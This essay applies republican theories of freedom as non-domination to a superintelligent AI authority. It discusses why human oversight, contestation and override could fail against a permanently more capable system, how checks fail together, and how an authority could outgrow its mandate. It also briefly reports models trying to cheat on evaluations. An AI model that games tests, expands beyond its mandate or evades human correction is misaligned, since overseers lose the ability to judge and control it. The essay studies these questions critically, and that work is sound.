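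Gaps of that kind have usually closed in time, or the advantage has passed to someone else. Children grow up, apprentices learn the trade, regulators buy the software that the banks use, and officials leave office. In an emergency, the Roman Senate could appoint a dictator with full authority for at most six months. Rost recounts that Cincinnatus took the post in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. A dictator who would soon be a private citizen had to consider how the people he had commanded would treat him afterwards.

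If a gap is permanent, none of this happens. People also lose the benefit of hindsight. A government may behave better because its citizens could come to understand, ten years later, how it deceived them. That deterrent is missing when an authority's subjects will never understand what it did.

Domination does not depend on permanence, since a master who has promised to free his slaves next year still dominates them this year. But permanence removes the ordinary remedies of waiting, learning and replacing the person in charge. Rost concludes that non-domination needs new theory to cover such a case, because Pettit took for granted that the parties have comparable cognitive abilities.

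Nobody can observe that a gap will last for ever, and several things could end one that looked permanent:

- The weaker party might improve, through education, better tools or some enhancement of its own abilities. It would have to improve faster than the stronger party, however. Overseers who double their speed every two years fall further and further behind a system that doubles its speed every year.
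- The stronger party might lose ground, because it broke down, ran short of resources or depended on people who decided to limit it.
- Others of similar ability might appear and be willing to do the checking.
- The task might have a ceiling. Anyone can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and after that even the most intelligent opponent cannot beat them.

So "permanent" is best read as the assumption that none of these things will happen within any period people can plan for. Anyone who applies the word to a real authority should give some evidence that they won't happen.

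### Hobbes's equals and Hume's weaker creatures

Hobbes denied that human beings differ enough in ability for the problem to arise among them. He argued that even the weakest can endanger the strongest. He thought minds are even more equal than bodies, leaving aside science, which few people have, because prudence is only experience, "which equal time equally bestows on all men" who apply themselves to the same things. He added, half-jokingly, that nearly everyone is satisfied with his own share of wisdom, and that there is no better sign of a fair distribution.

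Hobbes's argument depends more on people being equally dangerous to one another than on their being equally able. Even the strongest man has to sleep, and Hobbes observed that people lock their doors when they do. This equality requires that the strong be vulnerable and that the weak be able to plot unseen or combine in large enough numbers. His claim that people are equal in prudence assumes that they learn at roughly the same rate. A party that could gain a century's experience in a week would be an exception.

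Hume argued in *Of Justice* (1751) that justice exists only because it is useful, and he supported this by imagining conditions in which it would be useless. In one, a species of rational creatures lives among us but is so weak in body and mind that they "could never, upon the highest provocation, make us feel the effects of their resentment". Hume thought that the laws of humanity would bind us to treat them gently. But our dealings with them would not count as society, which "supposes a degree of equality", and we would be under no restraint of justice towards them and no obligation to respect any property of theirs.

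Annette Baier points out in *Hume on Resentment* that Hume's creatures are rational, so they can obey, hand over their possessions and resent their inferior position. They deal with their masters, but they are not parties to the conventions that create rights and duties, and they get no benefit from them.

Like the slave with a kind master, Hume's creatures hold everything by permission, so Pettit would say that we dominate them however gently we behave. Hume concluded that justice does not apply, because its restraints would be useless where the strong suffer no inconvenience from ignoring them. But the restraints would be very useful to the creatures, which is a reason to have them if the creatures' interests count for anything, as Hume's own laws of humanity imply. His argument works better as an explanation of how rules of justice arise. People who can hurt one another have a motive to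 agree on rules. The strong have no such motive towards creatures that can never hurt them, so any protection for those creatures would have to come from something other than a bargain.

Hume thought that animals really are in this position, and he also mentioned two human cases. He wrote that the superiority of Europeans over American Indians, which he took for granted, had "tempted us to imagine ourselves on the same footing" and to abandon justice and even humanity. He also wrote that men in many nations had reduced women to something like slavery and denied them all property, although he thought women could usually break up the alliance against them. In both cases people with power treated others as natural inferiors, and conquest and law did much to produce the weakness that seemed to justify this treatment. This history is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims that another group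 is permanently less capable. With superintelligence, humans, who have usually made such claims about others, would be the weaker party.

### How far present AI systems fit the description

No present AI system surpasses people in nearly every domain, but AI systems are improving quickly. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates them, measures progress by a model's "time horizon". This is the estimated length of task at which the model would succeed half the time, where length is the time human experts take. On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If a model solves even the hardest tasks, there is little basis for estimating an upper limit on its time horizon. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure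 AI performance*, noted that METR's estimate of 12 hours for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

METR published results from a larger set of tasks in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

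AI models do less well at work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Performance inside the companies is also uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that the company's agents complete 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that run and serve models.

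In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that agents reach 80 per cent reliability only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figures in the agents' favour. At the same reliability, METR's chart gives Claude Mythos Preview about four hours. The figures need not contradict each other, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, while real work is often messier.

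Scores also depend on how evaluators run the test. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, with one software set-up and 62.7 per cent with another. METR (2026) found that its estimate for another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat.

Company secrecy also makes checking harder, as it did with COMPAS. After working inside Anthropic from August to October, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses,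 so outsiders have to rely largely on METR's judgement.

None of these figures directly measures asymmetry in Rost's sense, because a task that takes a week to do may take an hour to check. METR's researchers could still tell that the models' evaluations were no use to them, so people can still judge at least that kind of work.

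## The argument that permanent superiority defeats contestation

People can still check much of what present AI systems do. In *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, a preprint revised in June 2026, Rost (2026) asks what would happen to republican freedom under an authority whose work people could no longer check. He concludes that such an authority would dominate people however well it treated them, and that republicans have no remedy.

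### A superintelligent authority with limits

The authority that Rost has in mind is far from a world dictator. It has five features:

- It is substantially more capable than any human or human institution across a broad range of the matters that governments deal with.
- A constitution confines it to one domain, such as watching for threats to human survival or verifying that countries keep a treaty.
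- National, regional and local institutions keep full authority over everything else.
- Human institutions have a constitutional right to constrain, suspend, replace or dissolve it.
- They must periodically renew its mandate.

He also assumes that there is only one such system and that it is minimally aligned, meaning that it at least tries to carry out its mandate.

Suppose the system verifies a treaty against biological weapons, and a finding against a country triggers sanctions. It reports that a country with a good reputation has a hidden laboratory. The country denies this, and human inspectors find nothing. According to the system, the evidence is a pattern in shipping records, prescriptions and electricity use, but no human analyst can see it. The other governments have all the legal power they need, since they may overrule the finding and will vote next year on whether to keep the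 system, but they don't know whether to use that power.

These generous assumptions make the argument more interesting, since nobody can answer it by proposing a better constitution with term limits and an emergency stop. But the right of override has to be only a legal right, because if people could be sure of stopping the system whenever they had good reason to, they would already have the control that Rost thinks they would lack.

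### The argument step by step

In numbered form, the argument runs:

1. A government leaves people free only if they have effective contestatory control over it.
2. They have such control only if they, or institutions acting for them, can in practice monitor the government, judge what it does and override it.
3. An authority that is permanently and radically more capable than all of them takes away this practical capacity.
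4. So such an authority dominates people, even if it never treats them badly.
5. Republicans cure domination by reforming institutions: they restructure oversight, narrow mandates or replace officials.
6. Here the domination comes from the gap in capability, not from the design of any institution.
7. So institutional reform has nothing to correct.

The argument takes its first premise from Pettit, who distinguishes theories that base a state's legitimacy on its benefits, theories that base it on its merits, and theories that require the state's will not to be dominating. He argues that republicans should prefer the last kind. Good results therefore do not count in a superintelligence's favour, since it could do very well by the first two standards and still fail the third. Being unelected does not count against it either. As Pettit (2009) points out in *De la República a la Democracia*, people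 can control officials they did not elect, even a hereditary monarch, and can fail to control an elected politician who does not care about being re-elected.

Rost bases the second premise on existing institutions such as central banks, whose mandates legislators do occasionally change. A right that nobody can exercise effectively would not have the same effect.

The argument depends mostly on its third premise. Rost defends it by reviewing what overseers normally rely on. They can look at results, but may lack the analytical tools to tell what caused them. They can demand an explanation, but they must be able to assess it. They can threaten sanctions, but a sufficiently capable system might get round them, and there is no obvious equivalent of replacing a governor when the governor is not a person. Nor can overseers trust a good track record, because the system could anticipate and shape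 the measures they use. If they look for better measures, they need to know whether these capture what people care about, and the system may be the only party able to tell. Judging the system therefore requires abilities that people lack.

This regress is convincing for some kinds of result. The governments in the treaty example can count outbreaks of disease, but they can't observe how many there would have been without the system, and their only figure for hidden laboratories comes from the system itself. The regress is less convincing for results that people experience directly, such as hunger or imprisonment, because they can recognize these without superior intellect. So the third premise is most plausible where results are remote, rare or hard to trace to a decision, and an authority could do a great deal of harm in these areas.

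The sixth premise seems weaker. Republican reforms seldom aimed to remove gaps in ability. A court can restrain a landlord without making his tenant any richer or cleverer. The gap would not matter if something could restrain the superintelligence in the same way. Otherwise reform would fail, but that already follows from the third premise. Rost himself suggests that a workable proposal would need several AI systems that check one another, which is an institutional reform.

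### Which failures need a new theory

Non-domination is one of six tests that Rost applies to his imagined authority. On four of them he finds structural failures, which would persist under any design of the system. He divides these into those that better institutions might fix and those that call for new theory. He calls the failures on the other two tests contingent, because technical progress might fix them without changing the basic case.

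| Test | What it requires | What goes wrong | Rost's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for decisions | The reasoning is beyond them | Needs new theory |
| Non-domination | People can effectively contest decisions | The gap gives the system uncontrolled power | Needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Higher levels take only the decisions that lower ones can't handle | The system's mandate keeps growing | Needs better design |
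| Resilience | Government survives the failure of any one part | Too much depends on one system | Needs better design |
| Accountability | Overseers can see, question and punish | All three abilities weaken together | Contingent |
| Corrigibility | People can correct the system or shut it down | Nobody has shown how to guarantee this | Contingent, but disputed |

His account of subsidiarity describes three ways an authority could outgrow its limits. Legislatures that see it doing well in one domain may freely vote to give it another. In a crisis it may act beyond its mandate, and if that works, people are likely to approve the action afterwards. Since problems rarely fit inside legal boundaries, a system good at spotting connections will keep finding reasons to look at neighbouring matters. Each extension could be sensible on its own. This matters for non-domination because a narrow mandate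 limits how much of people's lives the system has power over, and that limit might not last.

The diagnosis of non-domination is hard to reconcile with the rest of the table. To contest a decision, people must be able to judge it and get it corrected. Accountability covers the judging and corrigibility covers the correcting, and Rost thinks technical progress might restore both. If it did, people would seem to have contestatory control again, with no need for a new theory. He already concedes as much about legitimacy, if the system's reasoning is merely opaque. He also admits that calling the problem with accountability "contingent" may understate it. Rost could reply that a system might be correctable only because it was willing to be corrected, and that a ruler's willingness to give way doesn't give the ruled control.

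The purpose of the new theory is also unclear. Pettit's theory already implies that the authority dominates people in this case. It lacks an account of how they could be free while the authority stayed in place. Rost suggests that such an account might replace contestation with structural constraints strong enough to prevent arbitrary interference whatever the system's abilities. Somebody would still have to set those constraints and notice if they failed.

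### Power as a hostage to reason

Three years earlier, Sparrow (2023) had used Pettit's theory to reach a blunter conclusion in *Friendly AI will still be our master*. He starts from a 1970 remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that if we're lucky, computers "might decide to keep us as pets". Many people who worry about superintelligence hope to solve what they call the Friendly AI problem, which is how to ensure that such a system keeps caring about our interests. Sparrow argues that solving it would not make us free, because we would still be in the position of pets, even with a kind owner.

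He holds that power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason". A government must listen to reason and justify itself in terms that citizens accept. If they remain unconvinced, something must stop it, and in the last resort that is their ability to overthrow it.

A friendly superintelligence might meet the first requirement very well. It could ask us what we want, follow our debates and act as an executive that carries out our decisions. Sparrow sees some merit in this proposal, because AI can be a tool for our own ends. But the system would consult us by choice. If we concluded after a long debate that it was wrong, and it disagreed, we could not make it give way. We would then depend on its wishes as a slave depends on those of a kind master.

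This argument assumes that a superintelligence could defeat any human attempt to limit its power. Sparrow does not defend this assumption, which he calls "an article of faith" among writers on the subject. He can fairly rely on it against the people he is criticising, who think the Friendly AI problem is urgent because they expect that humans could not stop a superintelligence that turned out to be unfriendly, but he gives no one else a reason to accept it.

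Sparrow adds that we would fail the eyeball test, since we would have good reason to pander to a system that could turn against us, and would find it harder to make plans. He treats the test as a way to tell whether people feel dominated, and assumes that their feelings are usually accurate. That assumption would be unsafe if a superintelligence were good at putting people at ease. Pettit's own version of the test is about whether people have reason to defer, so it supports Sparrow's conclusion without that assumption.

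Luck (2024), replying to Sparrow in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out the further step from domination to a practical conclusion: we should want to be free, so we should not want anything to dominate us, and therefore should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist. Someone could agree that the system would dominate us and still reject this conclusion if the system offered something worth the loss of freedom.

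Rost and Sparrow agree that benevolence is not enough, but they have different worries. A system that ran on so many computers that nobody could ever turn it off would worry Sparrow as much as any other superintelligence, even if engineers could read and follow all of its reasoning. Sparrow's argument would not apply to a system that ran in a single building and was easy to switch off. Rost's still would if nobody could assess that system's decisions, because people would not know when to switch it off.

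The system that Sparrow describes also dominates people without holding any office, simply by living alongside them with enough power, whereas Rost considers one to which people have given legal authority. Permanence matters more to Rost, because if the gap in capability would soon close, republicans could use the familiar remedy of waiting. Rost thinks republican theory is incomplete and leaves open whether some bounded form of AI authority could be acceptable. Sparrow thinks the theory is already clear enough and gives us a strong reason not to build such a system. Sparrow seems to be right that the theory has an answer.

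### The condominium under an abler manager

The block of sixty flats illustrates the third premise. Suppose the owners replace their committee with an AI manager that is, and always will be, better at running buildings than anyone they could hire to check it. It sincerely tries to do its job. It is allowed to deal only with the building, and the owners can dismiss it at any time or decline to renew its contract after five years. The retired teacher then receives another bill for £10,000.

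She notices the bill, as before. But the manager makes thousands of small decisions a week about heating, cleaning, insurance and repairs, and it publishes them all. A rule that it must announce every large contract does little good if the decision that costs her most is a heating schedule that slowly wears out the pipes on her side of the building. To notice that, somebody has to connect the relevant entries among hundreds of thousands. An auditor with good software might find a few such patterns. So she has lost some of her ability to notice decisions, though she can still notice a cold flat or a large bill.

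Suppose the manager of a woman's building bills her for a new roof, saying that the old one is interacting with the drains in a way that will damage the foundations within ten years. Her surveyor has never heard of such a thing. He can confirm that the roof doesn't leak, but the manager never claimed that it did. A second opinion wouldn't help, because every surveyor is in the same position. Once the roof is replaced, nobody will find out what would have happened under the old one. She can still say how much a sound building in ten years' time is worth to her at the age of eighty, but she can't work out whether the new roof is needed to keep it sound.

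She could object that the manager got one quotation when the rules require three. But suppose it got three, kept the minutes and followed every other rule. She would then have to object to the decision itself, and the manager would have an answer that neither she nor her lawyer could fault. She might say she didn't believe the answer, but this would give the tribunal very little evidence to weigh.

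The tribunal may also strike down many more good decisions than bad ones. Suppose that 10 of the manager's next 1,000 decisions are bad, and that the tribunal judges any decision correctly 70 per cent of the time. If the owners challenged all 1,000, it would strike down 7 of the bad decisions and 297 of the good ones. A tribunal that knew this would probably start deferring to the manager, unless the bad decisions were so harmful that stopping 7 of them was worth losing 297 good ones. If it deferred every time, all 10 bad decisions would stand, and sensible, honest members would have given up control because using it made things worse.

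Enforcement is the exception, because the manager has no police and the state will carry out whatever the tribunal orders. The owners could switch the manager off tomorrow, so Sparrow's argument doesn't apply to them. Their power to dismiss it protects them if they decide they would rather not have such a manager at all, and it probably deters obvious abuses. But it doesn't help them correct particular decisions, because they can't tell which ones need correcting.

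In a country governed by such a manager, there would be no outside state to enforce the finding. Citizens would have to rely on officials and on one another, and the manager might foresee their plans. So the condominium example only partly supports the third premise. Superior ability mainly weakens people's capacity to understand and judge decisions. It may also remove their capacity to enforce a judgement, depending on what else the superior party controls.

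### Checks that fail together

A government can be reasonably safe even if none of the checks on it is very good, as long as they miss different abuses. Suppose three checks each miss 20 per cent of abuses. If they fail independently, 0.8 per cent of abuses get past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they all fail in the same cases, 20 per cent get through, which is 25 times as many, even though each check is as good as before.

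Rost expects radical asymmetry to turn the first pattern into the second, because transparency, questioning and sanctions all depend on the same ability to evaluate the system's performance. In the condominium, the auditor, the surveyor and the tribunal would not be independent checks if all three relied on the manager's account of why the roof had to be replaced.

Linked failure may be most dangerous before an asymmetry becomes fully radical. If each check missed 90 per cent of abuses, independent checks would together let through about 73 per cent and linked ones 90 per cent. The difference is much larger when each check still works fairly well, and anyone who tested the checks one at a time would then be satisfied with them.

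Checks can also fail together among people of equal ability. Rost describes how fragmented supervision, inadequate capital requirements and a lack of system-wide oversight made one another worse in the financial crisis of 2007–2008. A gap in ability also does not expose every check to the same failure. In a keynote handout, Pettit (2024) divides popular control into contestatory devices, selectional devices and disciplinary devices, which constrain a government from within. Some constraints work even if nobody can follow the government's reasoning. If the manager's contract caps annual spending and the bank refuses payments above the cap, the owners are protected from a ruinous bill even if they know nothing about roofs. But the cap would also block an expensive repair needed to save the building.

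Rost accepts a version of this point. He thinks that only three of his six tests (legitimacy, accountability and non-domination) fail from the common cause, and that the other three fail in their own ways. He leaves open whether institutional design could separate the linked checks again. It probably could, at least partly, because some constraints don't require anyone to evaluate the system.

### Whether the test is rigged

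An obvious objection is that the ruler in Rost's argument was bound to fail his tests. He takes the tests from democratic and republican theory, which require citizens to understand and contest what their rulers do, and applies them to a ruler defined as cognitively beyond every citizen.

His first reply is that the framework gives mixed verdicts on existing institutions. COMPAS partly fails on legitimacy, while central banks largely pass on accountability. This doesn't answer the objection that the verdict on a permanently more capable party is settled in advance. A test can pass some candidates and fail others yet be impossible for one group to pass, as a minimum height of 1.4 metres on a fairground ride is for toddlers.

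In his second reply, Rost accepts that the framework has commitments and proposes to state them openly. We can then ask whether each failure shows a problem with the imagined authority or with the test. This is a better answer. A test that a certain candidate is bound to fail is still legitimate if we have good reason to care about what it measures, just as a ride can have a minimum height because small children would fall out.

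But the second reply also limits the argument to showing republicans what their own ideal implies. The argument can't persuade someone who thinks the best government is simply the one with the best results, a view Rost regards as the strongest case for rule by AI. He answers that even people who care only about results need an independent way to tell whether they are getting them, so the problem of measurement returns without any appeal to republican freedom.

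The charge of circularity is also only half true. A superintelligence outperforms us by definition, but the definition doesn't imply that we couldn't check its work or switch it off, and that claim may be false.

### Where the argument can be disputed

Someone who rejects the conclusion could deny any of the following:

- **The system's power would be domination.** Domination is subjection to another agent's will, and an AI system might not have a will in the relevant sense. Even if it does, people who side with Berlin will deny that a power nobody uses takes away anyone's freedom.
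- **People could not monitor it.** The claim assumes that judging a decision takes abilities close to those needed to make it. The chess player who spots an illegal move by a program far stronger than she is shows that this is not always so.
- **People could not override it.** They might keep control of something the system needs, or its makers might build it so that it accepts correction.
- **Nobody else could contest it for them.** This depends on there being only one such system. With several, one might examine another's decisions on people's behalf, though people would then need some reason to trust the examiner.
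- **Domination would be a decisive reason against it.** Sparrow needs this for his practical conclusion, and Rost does not.

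## What it takes to dominate: agency and unused power

Floods and diseases can ruin people's lives, but they don't dominate anyone, because they have no will that people could be subject to. If an AI system also had no will, people might have good reason to fear it, but it could not dominate them. Rost and Sparrow both assume that a superintelligence could dominate people even if it never used its power against anyone.

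### Whether an AI system can be a master

In his 2026 paper, Pettit counts a system as an agent if it can reliably achieve some goal as circumstances vary, guided by its own representations of them. The definition has to be broad because he thinks companies, councils and states can dominate people. Some agents have only a fixed set of plans. A team of lifeguards, for example, may have one drill for a swimmer caught in a current and another for a swimmer with cramp. Other agents, such as the council that employs the lifeguards, can also work out what to do about dangers that nobody foresaw. Either kind could dominate people, as the lifeguards would if they could order anyone they liked out of the water.

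By this standard, the superintelligence in Rost's argument is an agent because it tries to carry out a mandate in situations nobody listed in advance. A chess program may also be an agent, but it has power only over the pieces.

Pettit's requirement that a dominator know about its power is harder to apply to an AI system than to a company, because a company can know things through its directors and an AI system has no such people. Someone who thinks knowledge requires consciousness can therefore accept that companies dominate people but deny that an unconscious machine could. But Pettit's reason for the requirement, that agents can't use means they are unaware of, doesn't seem to involve consciousness. Suppose a system controls a town's electricity, takes that into account when it plans, and would cut the supply if its goals required it. The residents are at its mercy whether or not it is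 conscious.

On Pettit's account, an agent that hasn't realised what it could do to people doesn't yet dominate them. The philosopher Niko Kolodny, whose book *The Pecking Order* (2023) Pettit is answering, objects that such ignorance is hardly an external check and that the agent will probably discover its power. Pettit replies that this makes future domination likely but doesn't mean that domination exists now. His reply seems right about a man who has never noticed that he could blackmail his neighbour. It is less reassuring about a superintelligence, which would probably work out what it could do as soon as it had a reason to.

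### Domination through a machine

Some companies have replaced the human supervisors of warehouse and delivery workers with software. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes programs that assign work, set efficiency targets, and cut workers' hours or dismiss them for missing those targets. The workers usually have no way to contest these decisions.

Some philosophers would say that the system itself dominates these workers, as others say market forces or patriarchy can. The usual republican reply is that agents dominate people through systems. In his 2024 handbook chapter, Pettit allows that social arrangements can be dominating, but only because they more or less ensure that some agents will dominate others. This fits the warehouse well as long as the managers can change the software whenever they like, because the company then has standby control over every worker, even if no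 manager ever looks at a dismissal. The software mainly extends the company's reach, because it can supervise every minute of thousands of shifts and a staff of foremen could not.

Suppose that nobody at the company can predict or explain whom the software will dismiss. The managers could still remove it, but they don't control which worker loses her job this week. If the software isn't an agent, her dismissal is more like an illness than an order. Pettit treats impersonal obstacles as limits on what people are able to do, not as domination. He also denies that people should take charge of every impersonal force that constrains them, since they would then have to regulate changes in their language, as the Académie française does. But the company chose to install the software and the state allowed it to, whereas nobody decides to install a change in a language. Pettit also holds that people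 can complain to a state that failed to put things right, even when there is no offender to blame, so the worker still has a complaint, though not one about domination.

If the software is an agent, the worker may have two masters. Kolodny proposed a test on behalf of republicans, without endorsing it, which Simpson calls the Can Do test. To apply it, we suppose that one party wants to interfere with someone, hold everyone else's wishes as they actually are, and check whether the interference would happen.

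- If the software would dismiss the worker for its own purposes and the managers wouldn't bother to stop it, the software dominates her.
- If the managers wanted her gone and the software would comply, the company dominates her. Both of these may be true at once.
- If the managers would overrule the software whenever they disagreed with it, only the company dominates her.
- If nobody could overrule the software or switch it off, only the software does.

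An artificial master has replaced a human one only in the last case. In the others, a law that bound the company could protect the worker. The test also applies to Rost's treaty verifier. If one government could secretly dictate the system's findings, that government would dominate the countries it had accused, however impartial the system looked.

### Inferiority and its limits

Kolodny thinks republicans have misdescribed what is wrong with slavery and caste. He thinks people object to being another person's inferior, which he calls subordination. As Pettit summarises the account, one person can rank above another by being able to interfere with her, by having more power over third parties than she has, or by enjoying more respect for no good reason. These advantages subordinate her only if they show up in the relationship, either because the higher-ranked person uses or welcomes his power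 or because she submits to it out of fear or gratitude. The inequality must also lack what Kolodny calls tempering factors, such as being brief, easy to escape or confined to one part of life.

Kolodny thinks subordination holds only between natural persons who actually deal with one another. In his view, it makes no sense to rank a person below a company or a state, although she can be the inferior of the officials who run it. An AI system is not a natural person, so nobody could be its inferior in his sense, but the warehouse workers could be the inferiors of the managers who chose the software. In his *Replies*, Kolodny suggests two remedies for inequalities that arise from a society's shared material and symbolic frameworks. People could have equal influence over the frameworks, or could change them so that the frameworks give nobody greater power, authority or unearned regard. Either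 remedy might work for software that decides who gets work.

This account usefully directs attention to the people behind a machine, but it leaves Kolodny with much less to say about a superintelligence that answers to nobody. He accepts that being under an alien power can be objectionable, though less clearly so than being someone's inferior. He could perhaps widen his account, since his reason for excluding companies and states doesn't obviously apply to a single artificial mind that talks to people, forms opinions of them and may think little of them. Sparrow's comparison with pets is unpleasant largely because it suggests that people would rank below the machine.

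Pettit's main criticism would still apply to the wider account. If subordination depends on the attitudes of the two parties, either can end it by changing their attitude. Torvald could end Nora's subordination by regretting his power over her and declining to use it, and Nora could end it by defying him, so one might even blame her if she didn't. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence would stop subordinating us if it regretted its position and left us alone.

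Neither human officials nor a superintelligence could govern us while leaving us alone. Kolodny therefore lists conditions under which officials can use their power without being our superiors. For example, they must use it only for impersonal reasons, be accountable to citizens, and be subject to their own decisions. Pettit points out that officials might meet such conditions merely because they chose to. A friendly superintelligence could also choose to meet most of them, but it is hard to see how a curfew or a cut in hospital funding could apply to it.

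The two theories therefore disagree most clearly about a benevolent superintelligence that no person controls, which would dominate us without making us anyone's inferiors. Pettit's complaint about domination matters more for contestation, because people who are nobody's inferiors can still be unable to stop a decision that harms them.

### Interference that will probably never happen

Even someone who agrees that a superintelligence could dominate people may deny that its unused power would make them less free. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend Berlin's side of the debate, take this view. As Simpson reports, Kramer imagines a gentle giant who could overpower all his neighbours but spends his life alone, foraging and meditating. Kramer accepts that the giant dominates them but denies that he takes away any of their freedom. Carter and Shnayderman (2019) argue in *The Impossibility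 of "Freedom as Independence"* that if possible but improbable constraints also counted against freedom, everyone would always be unfree.

Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, reply that republicans don't neglect probability. To put the disagreement in notation that is not theirs, let *p* be the chance that a powerful party will come to want to interfere with you, and *q* the chance that it will succeed if it does. If only probable interference reduces freedom, your freedom depends on *pq*, the overall chance of interference. Lovett and Pettit want protections that keep *q* as low as possible, however small *p* may be.

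| | Chance of turning hostile (*p*) | Chance of success if hostile (*q*) | Overall chance of interference (*pq*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human government | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| Friendly superintelligence | 0.1% | 100% | 0.1% |

On these figures, people are a tenth as likely to suffer interference from the superintelligence as from the government, but they have no protection against the superintelligence if it turns hostile.

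But the estimates of *p* may be wrong. If both the government and the superintelligence were certain to turn hostile, the risk of interference would be only 5 per cent from the government, because something would usually stop it, but 100 per cent from the superintelligence. People have centuries of evidence about how often governments turn on their citizens but none about superintelligences, and Rost argues that even a good record could mislead them. So people who care only about the overall chance of interference should also want *q* to be low, unless they are very sure about *p*.

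This narrows the dispute but doesn't settle whether Kramer's giant makes his neighbours unfree. Pettit holds that being under someone's power is objectionable in itself, however unlikely they are to use it. Repeating that claim is unlikely to persuade a critic who rejects it, and Simpson thinks the debate risks becoming a stand-off over the word "freedom". But even if Carter and Kramer are right about the word, a superintelligence would leave people free only if it were unlikely to interfere with them in future, and people would need good evidence of that before relying on it.

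### Whether everyone dominates everyone

If an unused power to interfere is enough for domination, freedom as non-domination may be impossible, since a large enough group could overpower any individual. Keith Dowding raised this "coalition problem" in 2011. Simpson develops it with an example in which three masters share a slave who is stronger than any one of them but not any two together. If one master is eager to attack and the other two are kind, the slave's safety depends on neither kind master changing sides. If all three are kind, two would have to turn against him before he was in danger, but he still has reason to ingratiate himself with them, and only their own goodwill restrains them. By Pettit's standards, they jointly dominate him, though none of them does so alone. Everyone in society is exposed to such a combination, including, Simpson says, kings, presidents and generals.

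Republicans could answer that only an individual or an organised body can dominate anyone. Simpson thinks this would undermine their own theory, which gives power to people who have not organised. Holidaymakers who could form a human chain have the power to save a drowning swimmer, even before they join hands. Citizens control the state through a similar ability to resist it together. Republicans must therefore either accept that the three masters have such a power over the slave, or deny that citizens have one over the state, in which case the state dominates its citizens.

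Lovett and Pettit reject this choice because not every group that might act together is able to. In their example, a woman runs through a park every evening. Any two of the people who live nearby would succeed if they attacked her together, though one alone would not. Even if two of them wanted to, each would have to know that the other did, and they would need a plan that was obvious to both, such as a place to meet. Strangers normally have neither, and asking a neighbour about joining an attack is risky, so such a pair might become able to attack the runner but isn't yet.

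When a black man comes into a café in the segregated American South for coffee, by contrast, each white customer knows that the others will support anyone who tells him to leave. They dominate him without having to arrange anything. Ingham and Lovett (2019), in *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, also use the barriers to collective action to explain why most groups lack the ability to frustrate an individual's choices. Their explanation draws on game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

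Simpson also objects, more specifically, that citizens who can control the state must be able to persecute any one of them. Lovett and Pettit reply that people will resist an unconstitutional government if they expect others to support them, and that memories of successful protests help create this expectation. They add that the norms behind this resistance would also turn people against anyone who tried to raise a mob. Pettit now explains this by saying that the people, like the lifeguards, have only a limited set of plans. Drivers can jointly avoid collisions because the rules of the road tell each of them what to do, but they have no rules that would let them jointly attack cyclists.

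Kolodny objects that the people could simply stop checking the state and let it persecute a minority for them. Pettit answers that they have no plan for stopping. This answer seems inadequate, because doing nothing hardly takes a plan. If most citizens don't care what happens to a minority, they will leave it unprotected without needing to coordinate. A better answer is that the government then dominates the minority because nobody is checking it, and republicans can condemn this without treating the indifferent citizens as a master.

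The appeal to coordination works less well for small groups. Three masters who live in the same house could easily arrange an attack. Lovett and Pettit accept that the slave may have good reason to fear them, but say that they don't dominate him until they have the ability to act together. It would be more natural to say that they dominate him, but less than one strong master would. Pettit already treats domination as a matter of degree that depends partly on how much difficulty or danger the interferer would face, and having to win over an accomplice is a difficulty. Moen (2023), in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, concludes that republican freedom might be possible but that its protection requirement is too vague for a definitive verdict. The example of the three masters suggests that he is right about the vagueness.

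Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, gives a different answer, drawing on Dorothea Gädeke's view that people who could interfere with you at will don't dominate you unless their power rests on a robust structural asymmetry. On this view, a mugger who catches you alone in a park has an opportunity to interfere with you but doesn't dominate you, whereas Lovett and Pettit say he dominates you for as long as the encounter lasts.

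### A single agent with nobody to persuade

The difficulty of coordination can't protect anyone from a single agent strong enough to act alone. The runner is safe from her neighbours because two of them would have to discover that they want the same thing and agree on a plan, whereas a superior agent doesn't need to find or persuade anyone.

| Possible interferer | Can count on others' support? | Has a workable plan? | Able to interfere at will? |
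|---|---|---|---|
| Two strangers near the runner's route | No | No | No |
| White customers in the segregated café | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Citizens of a healthy democracy, against one neighbour | No | No | No |
| A superior agent, if nothing can restrain it | Needs none | Can make one | Yes |

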